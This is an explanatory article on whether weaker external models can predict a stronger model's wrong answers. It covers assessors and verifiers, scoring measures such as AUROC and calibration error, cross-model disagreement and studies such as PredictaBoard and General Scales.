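# Can a weaker external model predict when a stronger model's answer is wrong?

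## What does it mean to predict another model's errors, and how is success scored?

Correctness prediction means estimating whether an AI model's answer to a particular question is right when the correct answer isn't available. The target model answers the question, and a separate model, the external predictor, then gives either a probability that the answer is right or a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". Based on this estimate, people can use the answer, discard it, or pass the question to a person or another model. The hard case is when the target is the more capable model, since a predictor that was clearly better than the target could often answer the question itself.

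Estimates for individual problems are still needed when a model's average score is good. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 79.8% on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) points out that this average gives hardly any information about how the model will do on a single problem, even if that problem is known to be very easy or very difficult.

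Predicting whether a model will succeed at a task is a different problem from doing the task. Zhou, Casares and colleagues, in *Predictable artificial intelligence*, call the target model's task the "base" problem and the prediction of its success the "alt" problem. One of their examples is a language model that sorts consumer complaints among five departments. If the model always picks a wrong department, its accuracy is zero, but anyone who knows this can predict perfectly whether each answer is right. A predictor needs to know where the target fails, which may or may not require knowing the right answers.

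Researchers test a predictor on questions whose answers they know, but they hide those answers from the predictor. This matches real use, where the true answer isn't available. *100 instances is all you need* (2024) remarks that if it were, there would be no reason to query the model.

### What the predictor may see

Predictors differ most in how much of the exchange they receive. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, write the options as three conditional probabilities, which in words are:

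- P(correct | question)
- P(correct | question, final answer)
- P(correct | question, final answer, full response)

For a multiple-choice exam question, the predictor at the first level receives the question and, usually, the target's name, so it can only draw on what kinds of question that target tends to get wrong. At the second level, it also receives the letter the target chose, which it can check against its own knowledge of the subject. At the third level, it receives the target's full response, which averaged 198 tokens (word fragments) in this study and also shows the target's reasoning and phrasing.

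A predictor is called an assessor if it sees only the question and a verifier if it also reads the target's answer. An assessor can run before the target does, which saves compute when the target would have failed and can stop an agent before it takes any actions. A verifier has to wait for the output. Zhou, Casares and colleagues consider it easier to decide after seeing the output, especially for safety, but note that waiting is not always suitable.

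Verifiers also differ in what they produce. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies "generative" verifiers, which write out their reasoning about the answer and then give a verdict. Xiao and colleagues mostly ask a model whether the response is correct and use the probability it assigns to the word "yes" as a score.

All of these predictors work from text that passes in and out of the target. Other methods read the target's activations, the numbers its network computes while processing a question, often with a small trained classifier called a probe. An external predictor doesn't need this access to the model's internals, so it can check a model available only through a paid interface. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2025), in *What should an AI assessor optimise for?*, see this independence as an advantage for accountability, because outside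 auditors can build the predictor.

The word "assessor" in this sense comes from Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed (2022), in *Training on the Test Set*. They objected that evaluators run a system on thousands of test items and then reduce the results to an average, and they proposed using the item-by-item results as training data. An assessor, written R̂(r | π, μ), learns from those results to estimate the result r that a system with profile π will get in situation μ. They wanted every deployed AI system to come with one. *Reject Before You Run* (Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to language models the same year, using an assessor made of 100 decision trees to predict the successes of models as large as GPT-3. The trees could not do the target's task at all, so predictors far less capable than their targets have been used since assessors were first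 applied to language models.

### What "weaker" can mean

The most direct measure of strength is accuracy on the same tasks. *Variation in Verification* uses every model as both a solver and a verifier, and measures its strength by its pass rate, which is the share of 64 sampled attempts at a problem that reach the right answer, averaged over the problems. The capability gap between a target and a predictor is then the difference between their pass rates when each works alone.

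Parameter count, the number of adjustable values in a network, is a common but rough stand-in for a model's strength. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B are almost the same size, but Xiao and colleagues report that they score 83.5% and 78.3%, respectively, on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. A smaller model can even outperform a larger one, as a 128-billion-parameter Google model did against the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the data-formatting tasks in *Reject Before You Run*, with three worked examples in the prompt.

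Strength also depends on the kind of task. The *General Scales* study finds that size mostly determines how much a model knows, while training a model to reason at length before answering improves its quantitative and logical abilities. A small reasoning model may therefore be weaker than a larger model on a history question but stronger than the same model on a logic puzzle.

Some research measures model strength with Elo ratings, a system from chess that infers strength from head-to-head results. A player rated 400 points above another should score about 91% against it. For language models, the contests may be games or votes by people who compare two answers. A rating combines the results of all the contests used to compute it, so a gap in Elo does not show how far apart two models are on the questions a predictor has to check. Pass rates on those questions, where available, are a better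 measure of that gap.

### Scoring a verdict

Suppose a target model answers 100 questions and gets 95 right. A predictor that predicts "right" every time is 95% accurate but catches none of the five errors. Its accuracy always equals the target's, so it scores higher on better targets without detecting anything.

Gemma3-27B, a Google model, answers 78.8% of MMLU questions correctly. Xiao and colleagues tested a simple yes-or-no confidence score as a predictor of its correctness and found that it was 78.9% accurate, about the same as predicting that every answer is correct. The score did carry some information, as a ranking measure described below shows, but its accuracy barely reflected this.

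The remedy is to count right and wrong answers separately. The error detection rate is the share of the target's wrong answers that the verifier rejects. The false alarm rate is the share of its correct answers that the verifier wrongly rejects. Papers often report the same facts under other names: the true negative rate is the error detection rate, and the true positive rate, the share of correct answers accepted, is one minus the false alarm rate. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two:

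balanced accuracy = ½ × (error detection rate + 1 − false alarm rate)

A predictor that labels every answer "right" has an error detection rate of 0 and a false alarm rate of 0, which gives a balanced accuracy of 50%. Labeling every answer "wrong" also gives a balanced accuracy of 50%, as does flipping a coin, on average.

The share of errors a verifier catches and the share of correct answers it wrongly flags don't depend on how often the target errs, provided the kinds of errors stay the same. Researchers can therefore test verifiers on convenient mixtures of correct and incorrect answers. Zhou, Xu and colleagues used four of each per problem where they could. But the share of alarms that are genuine depends heavily on the mixture. Suppose a verifier catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct answers. If the target is right 95% of the time, 1,000 answers contain 50 errors, and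 the verifier flags 40 of them along with 95 correct answers, so about 30% of its alarms are genuine. If the target improves to 99%, the same verifier flags 8 errors and 99 correct answers, and the share of genuine alarms drops to 7%.

### Scoring a ranking

Many predictors give each answer a risk score, and answers above a chosen threshold count as suspect. A lower threshold catches more errors but raises more false alarms. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one, so it can be computed by counting pairs.

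Here are ten invented answers, eight right and two wrong, in order of the risk score that a predictor gave them:

| Risk score | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | right | right | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right |

Pairing each of the two wrong answers with each of the eight right ones gives 16 pairs. The wrong answer at 0.70 scores higher than seven right answers, and the one at 0.35 scores higher than five. The predictor therefore orders 12 of the 16 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 12/16 = 0.75. A perfect ranking gets 1. A tie counts as half a correctly ordered pair, so a predictor that gives every answer the same score gets 0.5, the value for guessing.

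The same ten answers show how accuracy can be misleading. With a threshold of 0.5, the predictor flags two answers, one wrong and one right, so it catches half the errors. Its accuracy is 80%, the same as if it had approved everything. With a threshold of 0.33, it flags five answers, including both errors. Accuracy falls to 70%, while balanced accuracy rises from 69% to 81%. Which threshold is better depends on how bad a missed error is compared with a needless check, and AUROC does not determine that choice.

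Comparing predictors by accuracy can put them in the wrong order. The Gemma3-27B predictor had an accuracy of 78.9% and an AUROC of 0.707, so it ranked answers moderately well. Llama3-70B's confidence in its own MMLU answers was a slightly more accurate predictor, at 79.8%, but its AUROC was only 0.584, not far above guessing.

AUROC is noisy when errors are few, which is a problem when the target is strong. In the example, if the wrong answer at 0.35 had scored 0.25 instead, the AUROC would have dropped from 0.75 to 0.69. A test with thousands of questions gives a much steadier AUROC, but how steady depends on the number of wrong answers, and a very capable target produces few.

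### Scoring a probability

If people want to rely on the predicted probability itself, the predictor needs to be well calibrated as well as good at ranking. Among the answers it rates 80% likely to be right, for example, 80% should be right. AUROC cannot detect poor calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every risk score in the table would leave the AUROC unchanged.

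Calibration is usually measured by expected calibration error (ECE). Evaluators group the predictions into bins by stated probability and, for each bin, take the absolute difference between the average stated probability and the share of answers that were right. ECE is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. Suppose a predictor gives 60 answers a 90% chance of being right, and 48 of them (80%) are right. It gives another 40 answers a 60% chance, and 24 of them (60%) are right. The first bin is off by 10 points and the second by none, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

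A predictor can have a low ECE without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones. If the target is right 95% of the time, a predictor that answers "95%" to everything has perfect calibration and an AUROC of 0.5. When a predictor ranks answers well but is poorly calibrated, the calibration is often easy to fix. Xiao and colleagues trained a predictor on MMLU and moved it to TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, where it ranked answers well (AUROC 0.896) but gave poor probabilities (ECE 0.105). After they adjusted its scores with 5% of the new dataset, the ECE fell to 0.031 and the AUROC stayed at 0.896. This adjustment requires some answers already known to be right or wrong, which may be scarce when the target's work is too hard for its checkers to grade.

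The Brier score mixes the two qualities. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong, so lower is better. It also makes predictions look better than they are when the target model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. In *Reject Before You Run*, the assessor had a better Brier score on a tiny model that got 5% of items right (0.022) than on the largest GPT-3 (0.125), even though its AUROC was lower on the tiny model (0.636 versus 0.917).

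In selective prediction, the operator keeps the answers with the lowest risk scores and withholds the rest or sends them elsewhere. Coverage is the share of questions that still get an answer, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. In the table above, the risk is 20% at full coverage. Dropping the two answers with the highest scores leaves eight answers with one error, a risk of 12.5%, and keeping only the five with the lowest scores leaves no errors. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark that tests how well assessors anticipate language models' errors, describes the aim as finding a "safe zone" in which to operate the model. A predictor that misses many errors can still be useful for this, as long as few of them are among the answers it rates safest.

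## Why could a weaker model tell when a stronger one is wrong?

A weaker model usually can't correct a stronger model's wrong answer, but it may still have evidence that the answer is wrong. This evidence could come from four sources. Some questions are hard for every model, so the stronger model is more likely to be wrong on questions the weaker one struggles with. If the two models work separately and give different answers, at least one of them is probably wrong. Some answers are easier to check than to find, so the weaker model may spot an error in an answer it couldn't have produced itself. Finally, the stronger model will probably fail again on the kinds of questions it has failed on before.

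### Questions that are hard for every model

A weaker model's difficulty with a question can help predict a stronger model's errors because models find questions hard for overlapping reasons. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) compared seven models on 58 word puzzles with spelling constraints. Their scores on individual puzzles had an average rank correlation of 0.457, where 1 means that two models rank the puzzles identically and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated. Each model's correlation with human difficulty was lower, between 0.28 and 0.42. On these puzzles, other models' scores were therefore, on average, a better predictor of a model's failures than human difficulty was.

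Xiao and colleagues found a similar overlap on MMLU. They trained one predictor on the results of eight models and compared it with predictors each trained on the results of a single target model. Even when the predictors saw only the questions, the one trained on eight models was 2 percentage points more accurate, which suggests that the other models' failures helped it predict the target's.

However, this information is coarse. A weak model struggles with many questions that a strong one answers easily, and difficulty alone can't distinguish a right answer to a hard question from a wrong one.

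### Disagreement after solving the task separately

A verifier can also answer the question itself and flag the target's answer if the two differ. Suppose the target is right on 90% of questions and the verifier on 60%. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent, so the verifier is right 60% of the time whether or not the target is, and that they never give the same wrong answer. The table shows the results for 1,000 questions, and how they change if the target improves to 99%.

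| | Target right 90% of the time | Target right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both right (they agree) | 540 | 594 |
| Only the target right | 360 | 396 |
| Only the verifier right | 60 | 6 |
| Both wrong, with different answers | 40 | 4 |
| Total disagreements | 460 | 406 |
| Share of disagreements where the target is wrong | 22% | 2.5% |

With the 90% target, the models disagree on 46% of questions, including all 100 that the target gets wrong. The verifier also gets 40 of those 100 wrong, so disagreement can flag an error even when the verifier's own answer is wrong.

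But the target is right in 78% of the disagreements, while the verifier is right in only 13%. An operator who switched to the verifier's answer at every disagreement would cut accuracy from 90% to 60%. Disagreement is more useful as a reason to withhold an answer or review it. If the operator kept only the 540 answers on which the models agree, all of them would be correct.

When the target's accuracy rises to 99%, someone has to review 406 answers to find 10 errors, but the AUROC is still 0.8. The verifier flags every wrong answer and 40% of right ones, so a wrong answer ranks above a right one in 60% of pairs and ties in the other 40%, which gives 0.6 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.8. The AUROC in this example is (1 + a)/2, where a is the verifier's own accuracy, so it doesn't depend on the target's accuracy.

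When two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, so it is generous to assume that they never do. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both erred on a multiple-choice question, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on another. At 60%, the verifier in the example would miss 24 of the 100 errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions and found a rate of 87%.

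Assuming that the two models fail independently favors the verifier less than it seems to, because failing on the same questions only hides errors when both models give the same wrong answer. Suppose the verifier failed on every question that the target got wrong, but always with a different wrong answer. It would still flag all 100 errors, and its false alarms would drop from 360 to 300, because more of its failures would fall on questions the target also got wrong. In practice, models often give the same wrong answers. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found that even confident errors recur across models from different companies.

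The example also assumes that each question has a single right answer that is easy to compare. Two working programs can differ, and two good summaries rarely match word for word, so disagreement on such tasks produces extra false alarms. Disagreement can still expose real errors. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which presents a system for testing many models on the same application, describes a migration task in which the researchers tried a second model to save money. The second model disagreed with the first on one item, which exposed a wrong translation that the system had already accepted.

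Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measured how well disagreement between models predicts wrong answers on standard benchmarks, using small models of up to 8 billion parameters. Checking whether the verifier's answer matched the target's gave an average AUROC of 0.76 on MMLU, 0.78 to 0.79 on trivia questions and 0.90 on grade-school mathematics. Using the verifier's yes-or-no confidence in the target's answer instead gave an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.60. Having the verifier solve the problem itself was therefore much more informative than asking it for a quick judgment of the target's answer.

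But every verifier in this experiment was at least as accurate as its target, so the results don't establish that a weaker one would do as well, and another result gives some reason to doubt it. Gorbett and Jana tested a form of disagreement that takes less compute, in which the verifier reads the target's answer and the score is based on how improbable each word fragment is according to the verifier. For one pair of models whose accuracy on trivia differed by just one point, this score had an AUROC of 0.42, which is worse than guessing. They suggest that the signal weakens as the verifier's advantage shrinks or reverses.

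Asking the target the same question repeatedly can expose errors without a second model, but not when the target gives the same wrong answer every time. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) studied five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and found that when a model kept giving the same answer, disagreement between models was higher if that answer was wrong than if it was correct. A second model of similar size can therefore reveal errors that repeated sampling of the target would miss.

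### Checking that is easier than solving

Solving the task again is wasteful if there is a quicker way to check the answer. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike says that evaluation is generally easier than generation. Leike's example is a bug in a large program, which is much easier to confirm once someone has pointed it out than to find.

For some mathematical problems, checking an answer is clearly easier than finding it. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of recovering two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product. This is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a fraction of a second.

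Other problems become easy to check if the solver supplies a certificate, which is extra information that proves the answer. Suppose a solver reports that the largest possible value of x + y is 3, reached at x = 1 and y = 2, given that 2x + y ≤ 4 and x + 2y ≤ 5. Anyone can confirm that this point satisfies both limits. To prove that no other point does better, the solver can supply a certificate that says to add the two inequalities. This gives 3x + 3y ≤ 9, so x + y can't exceed 3. A verifier can follow this argument without knowing how to find the best point.

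Small language models can learn to check answers to a problem without learning to solve it. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Finding one is hard in general, but checking one only requires following the route. The paper's models, which had about a billion parameters, learned to tell valid routes from invalid ones without learning to produce valid routes.

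These examples don't support a general rule, because computer scientists partly define this class of problems by how easy the solutions are to check. Other answers can be harder to check than to produce. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will stop. A verifier could reject any program that doesn't obviously stop, but it would then replace missed errors with false alarms by rejecting many programs that do stop.

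Ordinary tasks also vary in how hard an answer is to check compared with producing it. Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) points out that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and that checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it. Finding out whether a new diet is healthy takes years, even though proposing it takes only a moment. Checking also gets harder as more certainty is required. Finding one security flaw in a program may be easy, but establishing that there are none means considering everything an attacker might try.

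Wei also notes that preparation can make a task easier to check. Checking code by reading it is tedious, but a good set of tests can check any program quickly. Good tests are hard to get, however. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that models were fairly good at judging whether a given program was correct, but the test suites they wrote accepted only 19% to 42% of correct programs. The tests often required things that the specification never mentioned. Discarding every suite that rejected a program known to be correct lowered the false alarm rate to 5% or less, but only 5% to 39% of the suites remained. The models wrote these tests in one attempt without reasoning first. Letting them reason helped Claude Opus but not GPT-5.1.

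A verifier may not use a shortcut even when one exists. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou and colleagues observed that verifiers tend to solve the problem themselves and compare their solution with the target's. This is the disagreement method, and it leads to the same kind of false alarm. Among the hard problems, 39.1% of the verdicts that wrongly rejected a correct answer contained a mistake in the verifier's own solution.

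With proofs, a weaker model may have no short final answer to compare. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians graded 1,860 steps in solutions that leading models had written to recent, mostly open-ended competition problems. When other models graded the same steps, the weaker ones marked nearly every step as correct, perhaps because they couldn't follow the arguments well enough to find a reason to object.

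### Recognising facts that a model can't recall

For factual questions, the advantage of checking over answering depends on how a model learned the fact. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, studied this "generation-verification gap" by training eight open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on 150 invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained the models on ten rewordings of each fact and, after each pass through the data, tested whether the models could state the fact, confirm it, and reject a false version.

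All eight models learned to verify the facts before they could state them. At some points in training, a model could verify facts well above chance while recalling almost none. The gap usually closed with more training, although one small model kept it throughout. Later training on unrelated facts reopened the gap, because recall collapsed while verification declined more slowly.

They also changed the answers to some facts and trained the models on the new versions. The models then gave the new answer when asked, but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. A verifier in this state would accept an outdated answer from the target.

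The gap also appears in much larger models. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 about basketball games from around 2013, and it gave the right score half the time. Shown a score, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the false ones. The recall and judging percentages aren't directly comparable, since guessing gets half of the yes-or-no questions right and almost none of the scores. But if GPT 5.4 checked answers by recalling the score and comparing, it would wrongly reject about half of the correct ones. When it judges the score it is shown, it wrongly rejects only 20%, though it accepts 12% of the false ones.

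These results are encouraging but indirect evidence that a weaker model can verify a stronger one's answers. They compare each model's ability to verify with its own ability to answer, and the researchers supplied the false statements instead of using a stronger model's mistakes. Plausible mistakes are harder to reject. On questions about weekly music charts, models were more likely to accept a wrong song if it had held the same position a week earlier or later. Smaller versions of the commercial models also lost more of their ability to reject false statements, which is needed to catch errors, than of their ability to accept true ones.

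### A record of where the target failed before

The decision trees that predicted GPT-3's successes learned only from GPT-3's graded answers. Such a record can be useful even when the predictor has very little information about each question. In the *General Scales* study, Zhou and colleagues gave one assessor only an average of numerical codes for the words in each question. The assessor could still learn from this that a model often fails on questions containing certain words.

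Some of what a predictor learns from a record is specific to the target, and some applies to models in general. To separate the two, Xiao and colleagues removed the target's name from the data for a predictor that saw the question and the chosen answer. Without the name, the predictor's accuracy fell from 78.9% to 76.3%, but it ranked answers by likely correctness almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.847 compared with 0.852.

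A record of a model's graded past answers can also help another model predict its errors without any training. Xiao and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the five past answers from Gemma3-27B that were most similar to the current one, along with their grades. This raised Qwen3-32B's AUROC as a predictor from 0.725 to 0.796. The smaller Qwen3-8B didn't benefit, so a predictor may need a certain level of ability to use such examples.

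Most of the work in this approach is grading the past answers. For a new target model, graded answers from older models can partly substitute for its own. A trained version of Qwen3-8B predicted the larger Qwen3-32B's errors with an AUROC of 0.877 without having seen any of Qwen3-32B's answers, about the same as a predictor trained on them. New kinds of questions are a bigger problem, since a record of a model's past failures may contain nothing like them.

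## How much can be predicted from the question alone?

Assessors don't see the target's answer, so they can only use how hard the question is for models in general and what the target has got wrong before. On kinds of questions seen in training, their AUROC ranges from barely above 0.5 to about 0.9, depending on the questions and the target. On new kinds of questions they usually do worse, and some do no better than guessing.

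### Building an assessor

Building an assessor takes four steps:

1. Run the target on questions with known answers and grade each of its answers as right or wrong.
2. Describe each question by a list of numbers, its features.
3. Fit a classifier, which learns from the graded answers how to turn features into a probability that the target is right.
4. Compute the features of each new question and apply the classifier before running the target.

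The features can be as simple as how often each word appears. Many assessors instead use an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that a neural network computes to represent a text. Questions with similar content get similar embeddings, so the classifier can learn which kinds of questions the target tends to fail on and use this to predict failure on a new question.

One common classifier, logistic regression, multiplies each feature x by a weight w, adds the results to a constant b, and converts the sum to a probability:

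P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Suppose the only feature is the number of calculation steps in a question, with b = 3 and a weight of −0.5. A question with two steps gives a sum of 2 and a probability of 88%, while one with eight steps gives a sum of −1 and a probability of 27%. With an embedding, the sum can have thousands of terms, most with no obvious meaning.

Training chooses the weights that minimise a loss, which is a penalty for poor predictions added up over all the graded answers. The usual choice, log loss, penalises confident mistakes heavily. A 90% prediction that the target is right adds 0.11 to the loss if the target is right and 2.30 if it is wrong.

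A few thousand graded answers may be enough to train a predictor. *100 instances is all you need* reports an experiment on 22 reasoning datasets in which cutting the training set from about 20,000 questions to 3,000 made little difference to the AUROC on familiar kinds of questions.

Some targets produce numbers instead of right or wrong answers, and the assessor then has to predict the size of the error. It may seem obvious that an operator who cares about squared errors should train the assessor to predict squared errors. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested this on tabular data, with tasks such as forecasting a household's energy use, and found that another loss often works better. They trained assessors to predict a "logistic" error and then converted the predictions back:

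logistic error = |2 / (1 + e^(−B × error)) − 1|, where B = ln 3 / (average absolute error)

An error of average size counts as 0.5, and no error can count as more than 1. An error ten times the average counts only about twice as much as an average one, whereas squaring the errors would make it count 100 times as much. This keeps a few very large errors from dominating what the assessor learns. Telling the assessor whether each answer was too high or too low gave it more information but did not generally help. These experiments didn't include language models, and the choice of loss may matter less when the only outcomes are right and wrong.

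### A weaker model's view of the question

According to the summary in *100 instances is all you need*, the decision trees in *Reject Before You Run* could have rejected almost half of the larger models' failures before those models ran. But the tasks were narrow, and it was unclear whether the method would work for open-ended questions about the world.

In *Weak-to-Strong Confidence Prediction*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) instead used features from a weaker language model. They reported that smaller models could predict "with high accuracy" whether a frontier model would answer a factual question correctly. The same group then ran a much larger test and reached a more cautious conclusion.

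That larger test, *A Systematic Assessment of Weak-to-Strong Confidence Prediction in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), used two target models, fifteen open models as predictors and six benchmarks. The weaker model converts the question into an embedding without answering it. A small probe, trained on the target's graded answers, then uses the embedding to estimate the probability that the target will be right. The method doesn't require access to the target's internals.

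Embeddings from Llama3-8b, a model with 8 billion parameters, gave an AUROC of 0.834 on TriviaQA but only 0.643 on MMLU. The signal was also weaker on benchmarks that require a lot of reasoning, such as SuperGPQA. One likely reason is that a question's wording often shows how obscure a trivia fact is, but is less useful for predicting whether the target will make a mistake in solving a reasoning problem.

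Keeping only the answers that the probe rated safest raised the target's accuracy by up to 17.9%, though most combinations of predictor, target and benchmark gained less. The signal persisted when the researchers changed how the target sampled its answers, the balance of right and wrong answers, and how they combined the weaker model's numbers into a single embedding.

Zhu and colleagues found that larger predictors weren't always better. Performance depended more on "representational compatibility", which is how well the weaker model's embeddings line up with the target's pattern of right and wrong answers. Suppose the target fails mostly on questions about medieval history. An embedding that groups questions by period makes these failures easy for a probe to separate, even if the model that produced it answers few history questions correctly. If the target instead fails on problems with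 many steps, the same embedding helps only if it also reflects the number of steps. A larger model may answer more questions correctly without its embeddings separating the target's right and wrong answers any better.

The probes transferred poorly between datasets, so Zhu and colleagues recommend them as low-compute estimators for the kinds of questions they were trained on. Once someone has graded enough of the target's answers, each new prediction takes one pass through a small model instead of repeated sampling from the target.

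### How many questions are safe to answer

*PredictaBoard* scores targets and assessors in pairs to measure how many questions the target can safely handle, which AUROC doesn't measure. Scoring assessors alone would favor those paired with a target that always fails, since its results are perfectly predictable, and scoring targets alone would ignore the value of knowing when they fail. The paper compares two self-driving cars, one that reliably detects pedestrians by day but often fails at night and another that is better on average but fails at random. The first can be safer because its owner knows when not to use it.

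For each pair, the benchmark plots an accuracy-rejection curve, which shows the target's accuracy on the remaining questions as the assessor rejects more. The main score is the share of questions the operator can keep while staying within a chosen error rate.

*PredictaBoard* covers 41 target models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. It tests 12 assessors on each model, combining four kinds of text features with three classifiers, for a total of 492 pairs of target and assessor. Most of the assessors were only slightly better or worse than simple baselines, and a few reached an AUROC near 0.7. Small language models trained as assessors did no better than these classifiers.

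The best target was 75% accurate, so reaching 80% accuracy required rejecting relatively few questions. Requiring 90% drastically reduced the share of questions that counted as safe, and above 95% that share fell close to zero for every pair. The safe shares were even smaller when the researchers applied assessors trained on MMLU-Pro to BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. These assessors might help an operator save money on questions the target has almost no chance of answering correctly, but they aren't reliable enough for uses where even a few percent of errors is too many.

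People also find the task hard. *PredictaBoard* cites a forecasting challenge by the researcher Nicholas Carlini in which participants barely beat guessing at predicting GPT-4's successes.

High AUROCs occurred only with accurate targets, and lucky guesses may explain part of this. Suppose a weak target knows the answer to 50 of 1,000 questions and guesses among ten options on the other 950, getting 95 of them right. An assessor that knew which 50 answers the target knows would still have an AUROC of only 0.67, because lucky guesses can't be predicted from the question. If the target knew 700 answers and guessed the rest, the same perfect assessor would reach 0.98. Guessing therefore limits assessors to low AUROCs on weak targets, but it can't explain why they do so poorly on strong ones.

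*PredictaBoard* bars assessors from seeing the target's output, partly for security. A persuasive wrong answer can't mislead an assessor that never reads it, but it can mislead a verifier, which has to read the answer to check it.

### Rating what a question demands

Embeddings represent what a question is about, so a classifier trained on them may predict difficulty from topic. If its training data contains difficult chemistry questions and easy history questions, it may reject easy chemistry questions. More detailed features can make this problem worse. In *100 instances is all you need*, OpenAI's embeddings generally gave the best predictions on familiar kinds of questions, but older and simpler word embeddings often did better on new ones.

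Zhou and colleagues tried to avoid this in the *General Scales* study by describing each question by the abilities it requires. They wrote 18 rubrics, each with levels from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's beliefs, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual the question is and how much work it involves, since ten easy additions are harder to get entirely right than one. A puzzle about where a character will look for a marble that someone has moved might rate 4 for understanding beliefs and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

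GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on all 18 scales. On a sample of questions, its ratings scored 0.86 for agreement with the consensus of five of the researchers, on an index where anything above 0.7 counts as good. The researchers added a measure of how hard each answer is to guess, then trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, on these 19 numbers for each question.

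They compared this assessor with two others, one using averaged word embeddings and the other a version of LLaMA-3.1-8B trained on the full text of the questions. Each assessor predicted the results of 15 targets in three tests. The first test used new questions from familiar tasks, the second held back whole tasks from training, and the third held back whole benchmarks. The table gives the average AUROC, with more weight given to more accurate targets.

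| Assessor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Averaged word embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |
| Trained LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings were no better at ranking than the trained language model. Their advantage was on new material, where the word embeddings did slightly worse than guessing. The ratings also gave better-calibrated probabilities. Their expected calibration error was 0.011 on familiar tasks and 0.037 on new benchmarks, compared with 0.043 and 0.121 for the trained LLaMA.

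On new benchmarks, the word embeddings did much worse than guessing for some targets, with an AUROC of 0.398 for GPT-4o. This is possibly because an assessor with no useful information predicts the average success rate in its training data. That average is lower when the benchmark left out of training is easy than when it is hard. If the test then ranks questions from all the benchmarks together, those from easy benchmarks will look riskier than those from hard ones.

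Several of these results are direct evidence that weaker models can predict a stronger one's errors. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly and OpenAI's o1 answered 84%, but GPT-4o's ratings predicted o1's results on familiar tasks with an AUROC of 0.853. The trained LLaMA-3.1-8B reached 0.848, even though a slightly larger LLaMA model answered only 46% of the questions correctly.

On new benchmarks, however, the AUROC for o1 dropped to 0.710 with the ratings and 0.704 with the trained LLaMA, so the ratings had almost no advantage for the strongest target. For GPT-4o, the ratings were still clearly better, at 0.826 compared with 0.740. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the decline to a shortage of very difficult questions. The best models still succeeded fairly often at level 5, so the data contained few questions that were clearly beyond them. The researchers expect better results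 from a broader set of questions that includes higher difficulty levels, but someone would have to keep adding harder questions as targets improve.

Training the random forest took about four seconds per target, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the trained LLaMA. But GPT-4o must give every new question 18 separate ratings, each with its own written reasoning, and this could cost more than asking the target. The researchers found that six of the features predicted about as well as all 18, so using only those would remove most of this expense.

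### General difficulty or knowledge of the target

A high AUROC doesn't prove that an assessor has learned much about its target. When a test mixes easy and hard tasks, the assessor may score well just by recognising the task. Suppose a target gets 95 of 100 questions right on one task and 45 of 100 on another. An assessor gives every question in the first task the same low risk score and every question in the second the same high one. Its AUROC is 0.80 on the combined set but 0.50, the same as chance, within each task.

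The questions in the *General Scales* study came from 63 tasks that varied widely in difficulty, so part of the 0.84 probably comes from telling easy tasks from hard ones. Holding back whole tasks prevents the predictor from simply memorising which tasks the target fails, but the ratings could still distinguish an easy new task from a hard one. *PredictaBoard* trained and tested its main assessors within a single benchmark, where differences between tasks could help less with prediction. This may be one reason its AUROCs were lower.

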